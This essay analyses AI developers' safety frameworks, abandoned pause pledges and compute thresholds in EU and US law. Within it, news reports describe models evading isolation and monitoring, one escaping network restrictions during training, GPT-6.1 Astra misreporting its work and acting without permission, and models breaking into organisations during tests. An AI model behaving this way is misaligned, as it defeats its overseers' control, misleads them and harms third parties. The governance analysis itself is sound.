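OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger in its 2025 framework, which warns that a model with High cyber capability that can also act on its own for long periods might get around the isolated environments and monitoring meant to contain it. The framework therefore requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, but only before large-scale internal use. It mostly covers models that OpenAI is about to deploy, and a model being tested is not deployed in the ordinary sense.

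OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using in its products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

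A rule based on capability thresholds is especially likely to leave a model without adequate safeguards during testing. The company tests the model to decide which safeguards it needs, so it has to run the first tests before it knows which ones are necessary. OpenAI's framework also calls for evaluating a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, because a criminal might find a way past the refusals. This gives a better estimate of the danger, but staff test the model with one of its main safeguards off. A safer rule would set minimum protections for every test of a new model, based on the worst the model might plausibly be able to do.

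OpenAI's legal compliance document has a similar gap. In May 2026 the company published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework's risk assessments apply to models deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, so that framework was supposed to cover what the legal one left out. Neither dealt properly with a model that does harm while its developer is still measuring it.

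California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### GPT-6.1 Astra and decisions without a threshold

In late September OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

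No capability threshold required this decision, because those thresholds describe what a model can do, and OpenAI objected to how the model behaved. The framework could still have blocked the release indirectly. A developer with a Critical model has to show that its safeguards hold up against the model's own misconduct, and it can do so with evidence that the model follows instructions and rarely deceives. An increase in deception would have weakened that argument. But the framework does not specify how much deception is too much, and OpenAI names no rule in its published explanations that GPT-6.1 Astra had broken.

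Those explanations also differ in emphasis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course", as if the company had simply declined to sell a product that would not serve its users well. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both can be true, since customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. Because safety and commercial interest both favored the decision, it gives little evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but very useful. The company has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards it discusses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

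On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past the restrictions on its network access and reached the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. GPT-6.1 Astra was not affected. As with OpenAI's other decision that month, no threshold required the stop. The halt clause differs in that it is triggered by a model's capabilities rather than by an incident.

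These decisions support relying on judgement, because staff stopped work over problems nobody had described in advance. But there was no written condition, so if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results, nobody outside the company could have pointed to a specific limit it had exceeded, and few people would have known about the results.

### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it missed that goal. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have been at that level, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

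By early December OpenAI had published several parts of a new approach, but apparently no third version of the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. Its November post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. These practices would cover the training and testing that the existing framework largely missed. But until OpenAI writes them into a framework, the 2025 halt clause appears to remain in force. That clause doesn't define "further development", and OpenAI has published no standard for the Critical level.

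OpenAI has also given outsiders a larger role. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors will publish reports, which could make it easier to tell whether OpenAI meets its own requirements, but publishing reports does not give them the power to keep a run on hold.

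On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like a halt clause for the whole industry. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. With common standards, a cautious company would no longer lose ground to its competitors. For the first threshold, they suggest asking whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

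They would base the thresholds on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of text prediction that researchers calculate from the loss. A company could therefore predict when a model would reach such a threshold, which OpenAI failed to do with Astra, but not which specific abilities the model would have by then. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone might therefore have missed the jump that came with reasoning models.

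Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. As Zvi describes it, a motion by Florida's attorney general seeks an emergency court order to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry rather than for one company.

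## Whether developers should bind themselves in advance

OpenAI kept its halt clause and had to decide in August 2026 what the clause required. Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its own pledge to pause without ever having paused under it.

The argument for developers binding themselves in advance has three premises. The first is that once a company has built a valuable model, pressure from investors, customers and competitors will distort its judgement of the danger. The second is that a rule its staff write calmly beforehand will be better than the choice they would make under that pressure. The third is that the company will keep to the rule even when doing so becomes expensive. People inside and outside Anthropic compared its early policy to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

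### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels meant it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprints an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, quoted the policy's sentence about pausing and replied that the conditions were very clear.

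The policy also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". They cite the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI would help to stop it.

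Version 2, from October 2024, required much less before Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

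An exception meant for a bizarre emergency had come to cover ordinary competition, since anyone could imagine a rival reaching a threshold with weaker protection. The pledge was thus much weaker on paper more than a year before Anthropic removed it. But the summary at the front of version 2.2, from May 2025, still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures, and few readers would have guessed how much the exception allowed.

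Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge in February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out that the starting point for future ones changed. Anthropic used to start from demanding requirements that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from modest ones and will add to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", but this adds no constraint because every company has that freedom.

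### Why the company removed it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

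Karnofsky added that a pause would probably fail as a warning. In the zone of ambiguity, a company cannot show that its model is dangerous, only that it might be. He expected that a company pausing on such evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a proposal to call the race a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader, because people suspect a trailing company of wanting time to catch up. No company could meet the highest requirements, such as protecting weights against state-backed theft, on its own.

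These reasons support an exception for when competitors do not stop, which version 2 already had. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and invoked the exception if needed. Karnofsky thought this would teach other companies that they can drop a safety promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient without alarming anyone. He also did not want staff to work from two incompatible plans, one with achievable goals and the other with whatever would keep the risk very low. He preferred to revise the policy early and openly.

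Williams and Freund reach a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge and explain why.

But a company that argues that only rules for everyone can solve the problem ought to campaign for those rules. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had done less than its own argument implied it should. Zvi was harsher, and complained that for years its leaders had declined to tell the public plainly that competition was forcing them to take risks.

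### Pressure on the assessment

Supporters of binding promises expect them to protect a company's judgement from commercial pressure. At Anthropic, a promise also added pressure. Karnofsky reported feeling pressure to declare models below the higher thresholds, and also to conclude that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He thought that if Anthropic alone had to slow down or pause, the company could suffer extreme damage for little public benefit.

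A strict rule leaves little room to argue about what to do, so people who dislike the outcome argue instead about the finding that triggers it, which is easier when the evidence is weaker. In the worst case, a company technically keeps its promise, releases the model anyway, and publishes a less honest account of the risk than it would have written with no promise.

Anthropic dealt with this by reducing the penalty. It could also have given the decision to people whom the penalty would not affect. The company accepts this in principle, since its policy says that the recommendations would best be carried out by third parties with authority over all the leading developers. Within Anthropic, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether an assessment is adequate. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are dangerous too, the board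 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve.

Some pressure remains after the rewrite. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if, for instance, AI is improving at double the earlier rate and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. The company can then be required to obtain an outside review and, if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, to delay. The 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic that METR described in November is almost at that threshold. It does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the company compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. But Anthropic must say whether it has, and it now has public shareholders, who valued it at around $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut that month.

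### Whether a calm rule is a better one

When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it had no valuable dangerous model yet, so it wrote calmly, but it also knew less. One of the policy's triggers for ASL-3 was early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not require ASL-3 safeguards and should only prompt more tests. The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic redefined it in version 3.0, again in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

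Anthropic judged the old trigger too strict, but the trigger would have constrained Anthropic itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse. Still, the July change addressed a real question, which was how to treat a case where AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, which is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. The 2023 version's failure to settle that case is understandable.

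Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He does not want to turn it into a commitment, because whether to pause depends on the political climate and on what evidence would convince people, both of which are hard to specify in advance. A company could instead publish a list of conditions under which it would normally pause, and promise to explain its decision if it carried on after one was met. That would leave room for judgement and still let outsiders cite the list when they question the company's decisions.

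A fixed line, even a badly placed one, also makes people stop and argue about where it should have been, which may not happen when they rely on better-informed judgement instead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without thresholds that can halt development, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Broken trust

Would the promise have held? Anthropic removed it before anyone could find out, and critics think that answers the question.

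Zvi thinks Anthropic did better to admit in advance that it would not keep its promise to pause than to break it quietly just before a release, and he does not say the company should have paused merely because it had promised to. He objects that it had benefited from people's belief in the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights against state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accused staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He also thought they had used them to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation.

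Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the original text and many colleagues' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, that this was poor judgement, and that he shared the blame. But he disagreed about regulation, arguing that the point of trying if-then commitments voluntarily was to make governments more likely to adopt them if they worked, and to avoid being stuck with them as law if they worked badly. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that the rewrite had taken him about a year of work, so "we can change it whenever we like" was never a fair description.

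Neither reply helps someone who took a job because of the pledge. A developer that reserves the right to revise a document has not warned readers that it may drop the document's central promise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, had long called Anthropic's policy empty. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to later do something safe and expensive had backed out when the time came. (His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind in order to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Hassabis kept his side of the bargain but Google did not.) He was right about Anthropic's promise to pause, but the policy as a whole was not empty, because Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters under it and still runs them. So far, the company has kept the promises that were moderately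 expensive and dropped the one that might have made it fall behind its competitors.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a pause very likely, so they saw its loss as less serious, and they value the Roadmaps and Risk Reports that came with the change. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change as an attempt to find the firm commitments that achieve the most in a political environment the company had misjudged. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if someone is still experimenting with it.

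### Two developers

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of promise matters. Developers A and B can each pause or continue, and each scores the outcome by its own mixture of safety and commercial success. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. A announces its promise, everyone believes it, and then B chooses.

| A's promise | What B does | A gets | B gets |
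|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continues | 1 | 1 |
| To pause whatever B does | Continues | 0 | 4 |
| To pause only if B pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |

Without a promise, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. An unconditional promise by A to stop leaves A worse off, because B gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If A instead promises to stop only if B does, B knows that A will match its choice, so B gets 3 by stopping and 1 by continuing.

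The good result depends on trust. Once B has paused, A could break its word and get 4 instead of 3, so B will pause only if it expects A to keep its word. The damage to Anthropic's reputation matters most here, because a company that says it cannot act alone needs others to believe its conditional promises, and Anthropic has just given them reason to doubt its commitments.

It also depends on A being able to check whether B has paused. Suppose B announces a pause and secretly continues. B gets 4 if A never notices, and 1 if A notices and resumes. An honest pause gives B 3, so B gains from cheating only if it expects a better than two-in-three chance of escaping notice. Inspection can therefore miss many violations and still deter B, though it would have to catch more of them if the prize for winning the race were bigger.

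B may not want a joint pause. It might think the danger is small, or be behind and hope to catch up, and so rate a joint pause below 1. B will then continue, and so will A. The conditional promise will have had no effect, but A will be no worse off for making it. Karnofsky believes the industry looks more like this. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he does not regard the race as mainly a coordination problem.

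Anthropic's critics could question the numbers for A instead. The example assumes that A prefers racing alongside B (1) to pausing alone (0). Anyone who thinks a second racer adds a lot of danger might swap the two numbers, and then A should pause even if B continues. Much of the dispute over the pledge is about which of the two numbers should be higher, and nobody has measured either.

### Promises that depend on competitors

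Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains three clauses about competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the terms of the example, A is so far ahead that B cannot overtake it during the pause, so A loses little by pausing alone.

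Another clause comes closer to the conditional promise. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary. Under the last clause, if a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

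The word "all" makes the matching clause hard to trigger. If there were five such competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. Anthropic would also have to know that all of them qualified, and it admits that it will often lack the information. Because the clause responds to safeguards that others already have, two companies with identical clauses could each wait for the other and continue racing without breaking their word. Karnofsky himself expects little from these clauses and sees them mainly as a way to signal intentions.

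*Coordinated Pausing* proposes avoiding the waiting by using a test result as the trigger. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are told. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after the capability has been studied and adequate precautions are in place. In the simplest of the proposal's four versions, only public pressure holds the companies to this. The first developer must still report its own failure, so the pressure on assessments remains, though it may be weaker because the company's rivals have to pause as well.

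States could make the same kind of bargain in a conditional treaty, under which no country has to slow its developers until every country whose participation is essential has joined. That protects each signatory from being the only one to slow its developers, but it gives each essential country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some have not. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to begin with domestic regulation, although the group had earlier published a plan in which international coordination comes first. The paper defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction, which a single country can start to do without a treaty.

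### Slowing down without the pledge

Just over three months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a way to slow or briefly halt AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this alongside a report published a day earlier, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

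Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 31 August 2026 it announced that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities that summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It is not clear that the old pledge would have required the halt or the pause, since it covered safeguards for models that crossed a threshold, and these were responses to accidents.

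In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agreed slower pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the plan. Companies should admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry should govern the pace together, and the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others. On 29 September it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord gives companies some assurance about their rivals' intentions, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that ignored it would risk only embarrassment.

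Within about three months, the companies had fallen short of their promise about evaluators, even though it was specific, recent and fairly easy to keep. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits them with letting evaluators in, but finds that they have withheld full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Still, outsiders are now working inside these companies, which few would have predicted from the text of the old policy.

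Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of pretraining for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the six-week delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time, and the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

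This counts against the view that a company will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance. It is also in tension with Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge, which was partly that slowing down alone would achieve little. But conditions were unusually favourable, because OpenAI had been pausing too, the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public, and the delay was only weeks long. Karnofsky had predicted only that no leading company would slow down alone by a significant amount. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if a safeguard needed two years and a competitor were catching up, which is the situation the pledge was meant to cover.

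Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Outsiders could at least ask about the tests and safeguards in the 2023 pledge, whereas the new pledge depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

More specific rules may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the speed of AI research. In his November essay, Amodei also answers some of the criticism that the company was not asking for regulation loudly enough. He wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent AI systems from fully taking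 over their own improvement, and to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under his proposal, a regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous, even if the developer had never promised to hold it back.

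## Numerical thresholds in law and the clauses for changing them

Unlike a voluntary pledge, which covers only the company that makes it, a law can cover every developer. Legislators have to specify which developers and models the law applies to, and the main laws on frontier models do this partly with a compute threshold. Legislators can set this number years ahead, but they expect it to go out of date, so they usually include a clause for changing it.

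### Why legislators count computation

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will need. A common rule of thumb for language models is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

Few other measures are available as early as a count of the operations used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, compares several of them. A developer learns how a model performs on tests of dangerous abilities only after building it, and how many people use it only after releasing it. By then it is too late to require precautions such as careful handling of the training data. Experts also disagree about how to run such tests, while there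 are fairly authoritative methods for counting operations.

Outsiders can in principle check the compute count, because data centre operators know how much computing their customers use. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that few companies visibly complied with, since each could decide for itself whether the law applied. Regulators have so far made little use of the ability to check compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute.

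The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, developers have two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office once they know a model meets the threshold. They can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it.

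President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a figure ten times higher, requiring developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use its 10^26 threshold. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties, including the published framework, only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

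### How the number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today. The table shows how much it would take in later years if training became three or six times as efficient each year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold yearly improvement | FLOP needed at sixfold yearly improvement |
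|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 |

At either rate, a model with this ability would fall below the EU threshold almost immediately. After three years at the faster rate, it might not even count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set a rough minimum of 10^23 FLOP for that category, up from 10^22 in the draft, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

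Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement at about 400 percent a year, which taken literally is fivefold, towards the upper end of the example. But this is a general rate, and the resources needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly.

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a strong model could already fall well below the threshold. It reported training V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek also reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model, on several math and coding tests.

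Reasoning models also weaken the link between compute and ability. They gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run and can improve further by working longer on each answer. The AI Act and SB 53 count later training toward the compute total, but neither counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. Ball argues that many thresholds set before these models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers now train models on text written by other models, which makes it harder to decide whose computation counts.

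In 2025, the AI Office set a compute threshold for companies that retrain somebody else's model. A company takes on the duties for systemic risk if the retraining uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. According to Out-Law, the AI Office assumed that nobody had yet retrained a model with that much compute, so it set the threshold before the first case arose.

The compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to an estimate cited by Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. In July 2025 the EU's threshold covered all frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models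 were likely to pass it within months. Many of these would have been well behind the best models of the day, and Ball worries that some will come from small companies that cannot afford to comply.

Raising the threshold would exclude the weaker models only temporarily. Some in the industry have asked the EU to adopt 10^26 as well, but if the largest training runs continue to grow four- or fivefold a year, that tenfold increase would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. It would also exempt more of the efficient models that worry people who want a lower threshold.

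Legislators therefore need to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to cover the most advanced models, because they expect new dangers to appear there first, the threshold has to rise about as fast as the largest training runs, but if they want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. On the figures above, the gap between these two thresholds grows between twelvefold and thirtyfold a year, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long, however often legislators update it.

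CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the EU's compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view. They thought that training compute should not determine a developer's duties alone, but might work best as a quick first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can still be useful if compute becomes a somewhat worse proxy for risk, provided someone examines the models it flags and can also pick out a model it missed.

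### Who may change the number

Each of these rules has its own procedure for change.

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | What they should consider | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Whether the number still reflects the state of the art, given better algorithms and hardware | Apparently not |
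| US executive order, 10^26 | The Commerce Department | Left mostly to the department | No, and the order is no longer in force |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state agency | Technical developments, research and accepted standards | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 | Probably only the legislature | Whatever the legislature chooses | No, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

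The EU has the most developed procedure. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers the law gives it. It first consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. It then sends the adopted act to Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, but neither can rewrite it. Blocking it requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

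The Commission could therefore change the threshold in roughly half a year. Even if training became six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of only about 2.4 in that time, so the procedure is fast enough to be useful if the Commission decides to start it.

The European Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, under the July 2026 consolidated text of *Article 51* published by its AI Act Service Desk. The text sets no date for deciding whether a change is necessary. The Act's yearly reviews, in the version adopted in 2024, cover the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but not the compute threshold. An evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029.

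Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that in January 2025 France asked for an update by that August. That spring a Commission spokesman told Out-Law that the threshold "should be adjusted over time". One of his reasons, that many models were probably above the threshold, supports raising it, while the other, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, supports lowering it.

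In the summer the Commission promised to brief member states on its plans. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that apparently made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update. The threshold was unchanged in July, and Uuk's round-up of EU developments in late November reports no change.

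France made its request 23 months ago. If efficiency has improved three- to sixfold a year since then, the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of 8 to 31. The Commission may have had a good reason to wait, since a higher number would have looked like a favour to French and German developers and a lower one would have covered still more companies. But the Act did not require it to choose a new number, or to explain why it had not.

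The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's capabilities and reach, for instance whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek whatever its compute. The power to designate makes an outdated threshold less dangerous, but somebody has to notice each model and make the case for designating it, probably after its release. Designation after release would lose the main attraction of counting compute, which was that the developer would know its duties beforehand.

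The US executive order had a simpler provision for changing its threshold. The 10^26 figure applied only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, which it was then supposed to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. A president can issue or revoke such an order without Congress.

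Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended the same tests a few months earlier. The department can only advise, so changing the thresholds in these definitions requires another act of the legislature, which the governor can veto. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

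California therefore has a date for reviewing the threshold, but no quick way to change it and no power like the EU's to designate a model that falls below it. A well-funded laboratory with no product could also train a very capable model without having the revenue that triggers the heaviest duties.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models above the 10^26 figure and also cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The second test would have covered one way of getting a strong model with little compute. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee it. The office can make rules to carry out the law, but an agency with that power normally cannot change a number set in the statute, so a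 new threshold would probably need another act in New York too.

### Planned adaptation

In the 2010 article *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for cases where regulators commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule and arrange to produce the evidence they will need to do so. They surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that did both. Regulators usually wrote a rule with the knowledge they had, and reconsidered it when a crisis, a lawsuit or a change of government forced them to.

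Since 1977, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each of its outdoor air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency took ten years to replace its 1987 standard for particles, and finished only because a court ordered it to. The five-year deadline had given campaigners grounds to sue. The new standard for fine particles, set in 1997, was disputed, and Congress then paid for a large research programme to inform the next review.

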